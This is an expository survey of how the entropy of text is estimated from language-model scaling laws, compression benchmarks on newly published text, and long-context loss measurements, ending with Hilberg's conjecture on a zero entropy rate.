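In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from plots in the Chinchilla paper and repeated the fit. The published formula matched the data poorly because the optimisation program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and because the original paper's main text had rounded the constants too coarsely. Because D is so large, rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 raises B / D^β by 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens.

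The corrected fit raises E from 1.69 to about 1.82. Chinchilla's predicted loss barely changes, from 1.94 to 1.97, but its reducible part falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. The original paper's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow intervals would require more than 600,000 training runs, while the original study probably used fewer than 500.

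*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and obtained an E of 1.87. With those constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss would be 2.02, of which 92% is E. This E does not have to agree with the other estimates because the text is different.

An unreliable estimate of E does little harm to the formula's main use, which is to divide a fixed amount of computing power C between model size N and training data D. C is roughly 6ND. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best model size by substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula, differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero. E is a constant, so it disappears in the differentiation, and the best model size depends only on A, B, α, β and C.

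### Different floors can fit the same data

The floor and the exponent can partly compensate for each other, so a curve with a higher floor and a steeper decline can produce nearly the same losses as one with a lower floor and a shallower decline. The two invented curves below differ by at most 0.01 nats at the four sizes that a researcher might have measured.

| Model size, smallest = 1 | 1.80 + 0.60 / N^0.30 | 1.70 + 0.69 / N^0.227 |
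|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 16 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| Unlimited | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the largest measured model, the reducible loss is 0.17 nats on one curve and 0.27 on the other. More runs and a wider range of model sizes help to tell the curves apart, but the largest models are the most informative and the most expensive to train.

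*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured this ambiguity in four published sets of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. The usual fitting program starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one locally and returns the best result. It doesn't show whether a better fit exists, or whether very different constants would fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for curves that fit at least as well as the standard one. At up to 300 times the largest computing power in the data, the curves they found differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss, depending on the set of runs.

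Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better optimisation does not always remove it. On artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the full range of predictions from near-optimal fits. Their method divides the range of possible constants into regions and calculates the smallest error that any point in each region could have. It discards regions where this error is too far above that of the best fit found so far and divides the rest further, until the remaining regions closely enclose all the near-optimal fits.

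This range assumes that the formula is right. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that combines model size and data differently. Both explained more than 99% of the variation in loss on one large set of runs, but when they were extended to larger models, the Chinchilla formula had about three times the error of the alternative. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted run grows.

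OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the developers accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a power law with a constant to models trained with about 10,000 times less computing power. This is good evidence that the curve continued smoothly, but weaker evidence about its floor. If model size grows with the square root of computing power, as in the Chinchilla approach, 10,000 times the computing power means about 100 times the size. At 100 times the largest measured size, the two invented curves differ by 0.05 nats, half the difference between their floors. The report also doesn't give the fitted constant, and the developers measured loss on OpenAI's internal code rather than ordinary prose.

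### What else the constant can contain

Even a precisely fitted constant may not equal the entropy of the text, because it includes any loss that stays the same as the models grow. For example, if every model in a series trains on the same amount of text, B / D^β is also constant, and the fit cannot separate it from E. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a series of small character-level models, which predict one byte at a time, on 8.5 gigabytes of text each. The fitted curve levels off at 0.657 nats per byte as the models grow, while the floor they assume for unlimited data is 0.411.

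Context length has a similar effect if every model in a series has the same limit, because a shorter context means a higher conditional entropy. The constant also includes error from any pattern in language that the architecture cannot represent at any size. The tokenizer affects both the constant's unit and its value, which is why Kaplan and colleagues say the constants in their own formulas have no fundamental meaning.

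Errors that shrink very slowly can also look permanent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example from networks that reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a small number of active features. A large enough autoencoder could reconstruct the activity perfectly, so the researchers expected a floor of zero, but their curves fitted much better with a positive constant. They suspect that the activity includes components with little structure, which the autoencoders reconstruct only slightly better as they grow. In a test on random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activity from GPT-2 small. At an exponent of 0.04, a network ten times larger still has 91% of the error, which is hard to distinguish from a constant. Rare facts and unusual constructions might have the same effect in language, though the experiment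 did not test this.

Two large models have already achieved losses below one fitted estimate of the lowest reachable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier estimate of 0.437 nats per byte for C4, a collection of web pages, in part of their analysis. On the same collection, they measured a loss of 0.430 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.417 for GLM-4.5-Base. The test pages date from 2019, so the models may have seen some of them during training, which would lower their loss without improving their predictions of new text. If that doesn't explain the result, the estimate was too high.

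### A floor for web text from August 2026

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are combined. They needed to estimate the irreducible loss to find what share of the reducible loss an ensemble removes. To limit overlap with training data, they used pages from an August 2026 web crawl. They selected long English texts that mentioned a date from June to August, with at most one page per group of websites. The sample has 96 passages of about 1,000 tokens each, some of which may still contain older quotations or standard phrases.

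They measured 77 publicly available model versions on these passages, but they did not fit the floor to those 77 losses directly. They used 28 groups of two or more models of similar size, from five families. For each group, they divided the average loss of its members into three parts:

average loss = E + A / N^α + c / N^γ

The last term is how much combining the members' predictions lowers the loss, and the researchers could measure this reduction without knowing E. The middle term is the reducible loss that would remain in a very large ensemble. Each family has its own values of A, α, c and γ, but E is the same for all because they predict the same text. Fitting a single E to all five families limits how far the estimate can shift to fit any one of them.

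The researchers first fitted c and γ for each family. They then searched for the E, together with an A and α for each family, that best matched the 28 losses. The best E was 0.317 nats per byte (0.458 bits per byte). To see how precisely the data determine E, they fixed it at other values and refitted A and α each time. They kept every E whose squared error was at most 1.26 times the minimum, a limit taken from a standard statistical test. This gave a range from 0.260 to 0.352. The irreducible loss can't exceed a loss that a model has already achieved, so they lowered the top of the range to 0.334, the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

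| | Nats per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest floor in the range | 0.260 | 0.375 |
| Working floor | 0.317 | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, also the highest floor | 0.334 | 0.481 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.491 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.570 |

The reducible share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is only 5% at the working floor, 22% at the lowest floor, and zero by construction at the highest. The data therefore do not show whether the best model measured is close to the limit or whether its loss could still fall by about a fifth.

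The range also understates the uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe it as a test of sensitivity, not a full confidence interval, because it leaves out variation between training runs and between text samples, and the possibility that the formula is wrong. The shared floor is questionable too. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which was published in 2020, so even an infinitely large Pythia model would have no information about later events. Its loss on text from 2026 should level off above the entropy, which could bias the estimate upwards. The test of eighty models on text from July 2026, described in the next section, gives a separate floor.

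Uncertainty about the lowest reachable loss makes other forecasts uncertain too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated how large two Pythia models would have to be before combining them beat a single model of twice the size, trained on the same data. Changing the lowest reachable loss from one end of the range to the other changed the answer from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per model.

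### A higher floor for short contexts

For most of their experiments with character-level models, the same researchers use a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The comparable floor for the public models is 0.458 bits (0.317 nats). The character-level floor is higher partly because those models receive at most 512 bytes of context, while the public models received up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,800 bytes. The character-level experiments also use different text, a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu. No experiment shows how much of the difference comes from each cause.

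To obtain the estimate, the researchers ran large public models with the same 512-byte limit and extrapolated their losses. The lowest loss they measured, 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base, is the upper end of the range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682, but did better than Kimi-K2-Base on the August 2026 text. The ranking may have reversed partly because the two models had trained on different amounts of FineWeb-Edu, which has been public since 2024.

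The character-level models provide little evidence for choosing between the two floors. Raising the floor from 0.593 to 0.638 increased the typical error of a fitted scaling law only from 0.0193 to 0.0200 bits per byte. In a related fit, the same change raised the exponent from 0.187 to 0.199, so a faster decline compensated for the higher floor. Fitting the floor as a free parameter matched the measured sizes slightly better, but gave slightly worse predictions for sizes left out of the fit than fixing the floor at 0.593 did.

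### Training a model to estimate entropy

Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, tried to avoid this kind of extrapolation by designing a model that would approach the entropy with less training. An encoder network reads the whole passage, including the tokens still to be predicted, and summarises it in 64 numbers. A decoder network then predicts each token from this summary and the preceding tokens.

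The summary contains information about the passage, so its size must count towards the total. At eight bits per number, the summary takes 512 bits, which adds 0.5 bits, or 0.35 nats, per token over a passage of 1,024 tokens. Adding this to the decoder's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy, just as the length of a compressed file would. Eight bits per number may be too few. In one test, rounding the summary to an eight-bit format raised the loss from 2.40 to 2.98. Adding random noise during training made the model much less sensitive to rounding, and the loss then rose only from 2.42 to 2.47.

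Badger and Neligeorge compared this design with an ordinary model on passages that filled the whole context. The losses are in nats per token:

| Training tokens | Ordinary model | Decoder alone | Decoder plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1 billion | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
| 32.8 billion | 2.55 | 2.30 | 2.64 |

With the summary counted, the new design still did worse than the ordinary model, but the gap had shrunk from 0.24 to 0.10 nats. Badger and Neligeorge predict that the new design would overtake the ordinary model after about 46 billion tokens. With less confidence, they suggest that at least 300 billion tokens would bring the decoder's loss close to zero. That cannot happen on new text if other estimates of the entropy are roughly right. At their measured 3.92 bytes per token, an entropy of 0.458 bits per byte is 1.24 nats per token. The summary can supply at most 0.35 of that, so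 the decoder's loss could not fall below about 0.9 nats per token.

The design can also estimate the uncertainty of a single token, by subtracting the total uncertainty of the passage before that token from the total with it included. This takes about 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model, which scores all the tokens at once, and the estimates are poor for roughly the first 100 tokens of a passage. The difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low, so the result is not itself a bound.

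The estimates were useful in training. On a small dataset, a model trained to match them reached a loss of 3.28 on new text, compared with 3.44 for ordinary training with the same safeguards against overfitting. This doesn't show that the estimates equal the true entropy, because a model can also benefit from imitating a better model's uncertainty.

Badger and Neligeorge give no figure for the entropy of English. Their models had only 75 to 250 million parameters, and the best total in the table, 2.64 nats per token, is about 0.97 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base's 0.638 bits per byte on similar text is a much tighter upper bound, even though the model had only 512 bytes of context.

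## Eighty models tested on newly published text

The floors in the previous section come from measured losses, which are too low if a model saw the test text during training. Tan and colleagues reduce this risk in Uncheatable Eval by regularly collecting newly published text. Their test of 80 base models on text from July 2026 shows how prediction error falls with model size when few, if any, of the models can have memorised that text.

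### Why old text gives misleading losses

A model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly, including words that no reader could guess. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Smaller models have memorised much less of such popular books.

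Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needed 0.39 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland* and 0.75 for three CNN articles from December 2025, after the model's training had ended. The ordinary compression program Zstandard needed 2.58 bits per character for the articles, and Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, measured 2.59 bits per byte for *Alice* with the same program, so the articles were not harder in general. Three articles are too small a sample for a precise estimate, but a gap this large is hard to explain without memorisation.

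Old text also distorts the effect of model size, because larger models memorise more. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 models on text from each month between 2017 and 2023. Two of the models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B, had trained mostly on web pages from 2017 to 2020. Their compression rates (compressed size as a percentage of original size) on BBC news were:

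| BBC articles from | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | Advantage of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 8.13% | 7.24% | 0.89 points |
| 2023 | 8.53% | 7.99% | 0.55 points |

A curve fitted to the older articles would therefore exaggerate the benefit of size by more than half. Memorisation may not be the only cause, since the larger model probably also learned more about the people and events of 2017 to 2020, and that information helps less with news from 2023. On scientific papers, where style changes slowly, neither model did worse on text from 2023.

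### How the test works

Tan and colleagues collected 500 samples in each of 14 categories, 7,000 in all. The categories cover English fiction, news, English and non-English encyclopedia articles, five kinds of scientific paper and five kinds of file from software projects. The sources include BBC News, Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub and the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, according to Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*. The researchers removed samples that were very short, garbled or nearly identical to others, and balanced the languages in the non-English category.

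The scores are comparable only if every model predicts the same text. A passage of 3,500 tokens under one tokenizer might be 4,500 under another, too many for some models to process, so the researchers cut each sample until it had at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers. At four bytes per token, that is about 14,000 bytes.

Because of the cut, the scores describe prediction with fairly short contexts. Each sample starts with no context, and even in the longest samples a model predicts from an average of only about 1,800 tokens. A separate run on longer documents measures how much additional context helps.

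The score is again the compression rate, and each percentage point equals 0.08 bits per byte. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its 14 rates. For the curves of rate against model size, however, the researchers pooled the bits and bytes from all categories, so categories with more text count for more.

The models range from 135 million to 36 billion parameters. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the analysis counts every parameter.

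### Scores by type of text

Google's Gemma-4-31B has the best overall score, 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte. It also has the lowest rate in most categories. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base ties with it on biology papers and beats it on the other four kinds of scientific paper. The table gives the lowest rate any model achieved and, for comparison, the result of the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M.

| Type of text | Lowest rate | Bits per byte | SmolLM2-135M, bits per byte |
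|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 9.17% | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| Markdown (software documentation) | 7.86% | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| News | 7.46% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| English encyclopedia | 6.98% | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Computer science papers | 6.52% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Biology papers | 6.43% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Physics papers | 6.24% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics papers | 5.78% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Python code | 4.15% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
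| JavaScript code | 3.70% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| C++ code | 3.16% | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The table omits the non-English articles because scripts that use several bytes per character make rates look low. The lowest rate on those articles is 6.09%. The fiction is fan fiction, so its rate may not apply to published novels.

Gemma-4-31B needs almost three times as many bits per byte for fiction as for C++. The difference per token is larger because tokens are longer in fiction. The median token length across the 80 models is 4.3 bytes in fiction and 3.4 in C++. At those lengths, Gemma-4-31B's loss is about 3.2 bits per token in fiction and 0.85 in C++, which correspond to perplexities of 8.9 and 1.8.

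Code was already easier to predict than prose for the simple models of the 2010s, which counted short sequences of words. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java had 3 to 4 bits less entropy than English under such models. This was true even though programmers constantly invent names for variables and functions, which gives code a larger vocabulary than English text of the same length.

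One reason for the difference is that programming languages have strict, unambiguous grammar, so few tokens are possible at many points in a program. But *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that Java remained more repetitive than English after accounting for grammar in several ways. It attributes the remaining difference to programmers choosing to write repetitively. Familiar patterns make code easier to read, and a name must be spelled the same way each time it appears.

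The low entropy of code therefore comes partly from habits that programmers could change. Markdown files from the same software projects are mostly prose, and their lowest rate, 7.86%, is close to that of news.

### How the rate falls with model size

Tan and colleagues fitted a power law with a constant to the pooled rates of all 80 models:

CR = 3.200 × P^−0.290 + 5.328

CR is the compression rate in per cent and P is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives these rates:

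| Parameters | Above the constant | Compression rate | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.20 | 8.53% | 0.682 |
| 10 billion | 1.64 | 6.97% | 0.558 |
| 100 billion | 0.84 | 6.17% | 0.494 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.43 | 5.76% | 0.461 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.33% | 0.426 |

Making a model ten times larger multiplies the part of the rate above the constant by 10^−0.290, or 0.51, which roughly halves it. The first tenfold increase lowers the rate by 1.56 percentage points, the second by 0.80 and the third by 0.41. A model with a trillion parameters would still need about two thirds as many bits as one with a billion.

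The curve explains 91.5% of the variation among the models. Its typical error is 0.29 points, which is small compared with the gain from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters but not much smaller than the predicted gain from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

Separate fits for each type of text have quite different shapes. For fiction and for the five kinds of software file, the formulas are

fiction: CR = 5.743 × P^−0.146 + 5.996

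code: CR = 3.140 × P^−0.317 + 4.040

| Parameters | Fiction, bits per byte | Code, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.939 | 0.574 |
| 10 billion | 0.808 | 0.444 |
| 100 billion | 0.714 | 0.382 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.647 | 0.351 |
| Unlimited | 0.480 | 0.323 |

For code, a tenfold increase in parameters removes 52% of the loss above the constant, but for fiction it removes only 29%. Halving the loss above the constant takes about 9 times as many parameters for code and about 115 times as many for fiction. If both formulas held, a model with a trillion parameters would have a loss close to the constant on code, while a quarter of its loss on fiction would still be above the constant.

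The small exponent for fiction could also arise because the curve bends too little over the measured sizes to determine the constant.

### Whether the constant is a limit

The largest of the 80 models has 36 billion parameters, so the test provides no direct evidence about models with 100 billion or a trillion. At 31 billion parameters, the size of the best model, the fitted curve is still 1.18 points above its constant, which is the estimated limit. The estimate therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape for models larger than any tested.

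In a separate test, *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression* (Larsen, 2025) included a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and measured rates on text published after 1 January 2025. Llama scored 7.01% on English Wikipedia and 3.92% on Python code, compared with 7.29% and 4.00% for Gemma-3-27B. These advantages of 0.28 and 0.08 points are smaller than the 0.36 and 0.25 points that the 2026 fits for those categories predict from the difference in size. On Danish news, the larger model did worse. Two models from different developers cannot establish the shape of a curve, but this comparison does not suggest that the formula underestimates the benefit of size.

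Differences between developers' models are a more serious problem. Among the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, overall scores range from 6.59% for Qwen3.5-9B-Base to 7.60% for Falcon3-7B-Base. This one-point gap is larger than the gain the formula predicts from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The models also differ in age, architecture, and the amount and kind of text they trained on. Where these differences vary with size, the formula counts their effects as effects of size.

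Individual scores clearly reflect the choice of training data. Llama-2-13B, from 2023, predicts news from July 2026 better than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base (7.99% against 8.25%), though it is much worse at C++ (4.37% against 3.33%). Tan and colleagues looked for such patterns by comparing each model's rate on a type of text with the rate expected from its overall score. Models that did unusually well on scientific papers also tended to do unusually well on code (a correlation of 0.84), and the same was true of news and fiction (0.81). There was practically no such relationship between code and news.

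One way to reduce the influence of weaker recipes is to use only the best models at each size. The researchers kept a model only if no other of the same size or smaller had a lower rate, which left 20 of the 80. The constant for all categories together then fell from 5.328% to 5.016%. For single types of text, it moved in both directions:

| Type of text | Constant, all 80 models | Constant, best models at each size |
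|---|---|---|
| All categories | 5.33% (0.426 bits per byte) | 5.02% (0.401) |
| Scientific papers | 5.54% (0.443) | 5.41% (0.433) |
| Code | 4.04% (0.323) | 3.83% (0.306) |
| Encyclopedia | 5.76% (0.460) | 6.66% (0.533) |
| News | 6.12% (0.490) | 6.64% (0.531) |
| English fiction | 6.00% (0.480) | 7.48% (0.598) |

The two curves for fiction cannot both be right, because beyond about 700 billion parameters the curve for the best models lies above the curve for all models, which would make the best models worse than average. The encyclopedia constant of 6.66%, supposedly a lower limit, may also be too high. Gemma-4-31B scores 6.98% on English articles and 6.09% on the others, so its combined rate is already below that limit unless English articles supply more than 64% of the bytes.

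The fit to the best models explains 99.2% of the variation in the overall rate. Part of this close fit comes from the selection, which keeps only models that beat every smaller one, so the rate must fall as size increases. The selection also favours models that happened to train on text resembling the test. A better-trained model of any size could shift the line again.

The constant of 0.426 bits per byte is within the range of 0.375 to 0.481 that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave for web pages from August 2026. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because more than a third of the categories here are software files, which lower the average. News and encyclopedia articles are more like ordinary web pages, and their constants range from 0.46 to 0.53. For code and scientific papers, the two fits differ by less than 0.02 bits per byte, so those constants depend little on which models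 are included. For fiction, the fits differ by 0.12, so the test shows little about the limit except that it is no higher than 0.73, which a model has already reached.

### Contamination that may remain

A recently published text may not be new to a model. Tan and colleagues point out that developers do not always disclose when their training data end, and that copies of a text may have appeared before its official publication. The risk grows with time, because later models can train on the published test set. Another possible distortion is that people now write some text and code with the help of language models, which may make it easier for other models to predict. The filters that the researchers describe would not remove such text.

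Tacconelli separately tested his compression program, Nacrith, on one long document. Nacrith uses SmolLM2-135M, which came out in October 2024, and the British government published the document, a technical report about deprivation in England, a year later. Nacrith compressed the report from 333,794 bytes to 30,171, or 0.723 bits per byte. It compressed *Alice in Wonderland* less, to 0.918 bits per byte, even though the book was almost certainly in the training data. Tacconelli concludes that memorisation is not the main reason for the program's good results.

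The comparison supports that conclusion for this small model, but it does not rule out memorisation, because the report is an easier text. CMIX, a compression program that contains no pre-trained language model, needed 30% fewer bits per byte for the report than for *Alice*, while Nacrith needed only 21% fewer. Some of the gap between these reductions may come from memorised parts of *Alice*, and some from the report's greater length, which gives CMIX more text to learn from.

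The 0.723 figure also depends on more than the language model. Nacrith counts which short sequences of tokens have occurred earlier in the document, and where those counts make the next token nearly certain, it uses them instead of the model. In one test, adding this step lowered the figure for *Alice* from 1.34 to 0.94 bits per byte. FineZip, a program that uses the same language model without these counts and with less precise coding, needed 0.977 bits per byte for the government report. That is close to the 0.92 that SmolLM2-135M scored on the news and English encyclopedia articles of July 2026.

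## How prediction improves with longer context

The limits estimated from the July 2026 test apply to fairly short contexts, and the lowest reachable loss for a long document may be well below them. Measurements of how much long contexts help are also relevant to an older dispute over whether the entropy of English has a positive limit.

### Loss over the first 10,000 characters

Scheibner and colleagues measured how the loss of four open models changes with the amount of preceding text. Three of them, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, are published models trained on trillions of tokens. The researchers trained the fourth, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, themselves on at most a hundredth as much text. They tested the models on web pages from C4, ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia, BBC news, two poetry collections, and stories with their summaries and analyses.

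For the main measurement, they took 30,000 web pages of at least 4,096 tokens, removed up to 100 characters from the start of each, and averaged the loss at each position across the pages. Every page was long enough to cover all the positions, so a fall in loss could not come from a changing mix of pages. They converted tokens to characters using each model's average token length. Their own model could use only 2,048 tokens.

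With 100 characters of context, the losses on web pages were between Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. They kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts, around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Wikipedia articles also became steadily easier to predict. Poetry had a much higher loss, which seemed to level off. The researchers do not know whether such differences come from the texts themselves or from the models' training data. Poems are also short, so a long sample may contain several, and earlier poems may be little help in predicting later ones.

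Beyond 1,000 characters, the three published models had almost identical losses on web pages. The July 2026 test shows that better prediction is possible, so these similar losses don't mean that the models had reached a limit set by the language. On news, Llama 3.2 1B and the base version of Qwen3 8B had similar compression rates of 9.08% and 8.61%, while Gemma-4-31B reached 7.46%.

### Later positions in scientific papers

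Tan and colleagues made a similar measurement on their newly published texts. They tested 54 models on four categories of scientific paper, keeping up to 32 KiB (32,768 bytes) of each document. They spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes, which let them compare models with different tokenizers at the same position. They averaged the compression rate within each of five intervals, from 1–2 KiB to 16–32 KiB, and fitted a straight line to the averages against the logarithm of position.

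| Model | How it uses context | Change per doubling of position | Total fall from first to last interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-7B | Attention and recurrence | −0.454 points | 1.81 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Attention | −0.426 points | 1.70 points |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | Recurrence | −0.314 points | 1.27 points |

For Qwen3-8B-Base, each doubling of position lowers the rate by 0.426 percentage points, or 0.034 bits per byte. The total fall of 1.70 points is larger than the 1.42 points that the size formula for scientific papers predicts for going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters.

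The straight line cannot continue indefinitely. Qwen3-8B-Base averages about 6.7% on these kinds of paper in the main test, so at 0.426 points per doubling its rate would reach zero after about 16 more doublings. The line describes only the measured range, so it cannot be used to estimate a limit.

How much longer context helps also depends on the model. Attention gives a model access to any earlier token in its context, while a recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary. The recurrent RWKV7-G1J-7.2B is 0.07 points ahead of the attention-based Qwen3-8B-Base at 1–2 KiB but 0.37 points behind at 16–32 KiB. Older RWKV models, trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens, fall further behind as context grows than newer ones trained on 16,384.

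In both studies, the tokens with the most context are also furthest into the document. If the later parts of papers and web pages are easier to predict for other reasons, such as standard wording near the end, the curves exaggerate the value of context. The figures for papers may also reflect a changing mix of documents, because only the longer papers reach the last interval. A better-controlled test would have a model predict the same passage with different amounts of the preceding text.

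### More tokens become almost certain

Scheibner and colleagues found that longer context lowers the average loss both by improving all predictions slightly and by improving a few greatly, in roughly equal parts. They calculated the entropy of each next-token distribution that OLMo 2 produced. As the context grew, the model assigned nearly all the probability to one token at a growing share of positions, and the entropy at the other positions slowly decreased. Short contexts produced no cluster of these near-certain predictions, even though the rules of spelling and grammar apply there too.

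The study does not identify the tokens involved, but they probably include repeated names and phrases. Once an article has mentioned Thessaloniki, for example, the first few letters are enough to predict the rest of the name the next time it appears. The certainty also seems justified on average for every model except Qwen3. At long contexts, the average entropy of these models' predictions was close to their loss, as it would be for a calibrated model. The average entropy of Qwen3's predictions was lower than its loss, so it was overconfident.

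Models learn to use distant context late in training. Scheibner and colleagues tested versions of their own model saved at regular intervals and found that the loss at short contexts quickly approached its final value, while the loss at long contexts was still falling. The effect was small, but it means that a curve of loss against context length can flatten because of too little training rather than a limit in the text.

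### Characters thousands of positions apart

Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a distance d and calculated the mutual information:

I(d) = Σ Q(c, c′) log₂ [Q(c, c′) / (Q(c) Q(c′))]

Here Q(c, c′) is the share of pairs at distance d that consist of c followed by c′, and Q(c) is the overall share of character c. I(d) is the average number of bits that knowing one character saves in predicting the other, if nothing else is known, and is zero if the two are independent. With 93 characters and about a billion pairs, the error from limited data is roughly 93² / 10⁹, or 0.00001 bits.

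Most of the mutual information disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remains at distances of thousands of characters. On C4, this remainder falls roughly as d^−0.12, where d is the distance, so a tenfold increase in distance leaves 76% of it. On Wikipedia it is smaller and drops more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters, which is consistent with the slower improvement of the models' predictions there.

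These correlations show that distant characters are related, but not that one directly affects the other. On a page of sports results, a digit near the top makes a digit near the bottom more likely because both belong to the same kind of page. If each character depended only on the previous 1,000, a perfect predictor would stop improving at 1,000 characters of context. If the loss keeps falling beyond that, the cause could likewise be direct links across longer distances or something the whole text shares.

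### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results with logarithmic scales on both axes. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), about a dozen points lay close to a straight line, which on such axes indicates a power law. Hilberg conjectured that the total entropy of a block of n characters grows roughly in proportion to √n. The conditional entropy is how much one more character adds to this total, so it would fall in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as much context would halve the uncertainty about the next character, and the entropy rate, which is the limit of the conditional entropy as n grows, would be zero.

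Scheibner and colleagues contrast this with the plateau they see in Shannon's results. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* describes Shannon as unconvinced of any particular long-run behaviour. His data ended at 100 letters, so they could not have settled the question.

Later researchers separated two claims that Hilberg had combined. In the more general formula, the total entropy is approximately

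H(n) = hn + Cn^β

where h is the entropy rate, C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. The conditional entropy is then about h + βC / n^(1−β). It can fall as a power law towards any value of h, and Hilberg's original conjecture is the case in which h is zero and β is 1/2.

*Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) describes artificial sources of both kinds. In a Santa Fe process, coin flips determine the answers to an endless list of yes-or-no questions before the text begins. Each token names a randomly chosen question and gives its answer, and some questions are more likely to be chosen than others. An answer carries one bit of information the first time its question appears and none after that. New questions become rarer as the text grows, so the conditional entropy falls as a power law. It levels off above zero because the choice of the next question remains random.

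Dębowski's multiperiodic processes have an entropy rate of zero. A fixed rule generates a sequence of numbers from random starting points, one for each number. A number's first appearance reveals its starting point, and only first appearances add information. New numbers become ever rarer but never stop appearing, so the total entropy grows without limit while the entropy per token approaches zero. Dębowski considers these processes too rigidly periodic to be useful models of language, but they show that a text can continue to contain new information even if its entropy rate is zero.

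### What the new measurements show about the conjecture

Loss on web text does not plateau, which fits Hilberg's conjecture, but it declines much more slowly than he expected. If the uncertainty were 1 bit with 100 characters of context and fell in proportion to 1/√n, it would be 0.1 bits with 10,000. The models' losses are several times higher. This does not refute the conjecture, because a better predictor might have a much lower loss.

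The measurements do not confirm it either, because curves with different floors can fit the same data, as with scaling laws. Two invented curves illustrate this, with n in characters and the loss in bits per character:

| Context | 0.80 × (n / 1,000)^−0.04 | 0.60 + 0.20 × (n / 1,000)^−0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
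| Unlimited | 0 | 0.60 |

Other arguments for a zero entropy rate are also weak. One relies on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, but Dębowski notes that fitting a constant is difficult, as usual. Another used the length of the longest repeated passages in texts, but it turned out to concern Rényi entropy rather than Shannon entropy. In *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015), Dębowski wrote that there was overwhelming evidence for a positive rate of about 1 bit per character. In the later *Multiperiodic Processes*, he is no longer completely certain that the rate is positive.

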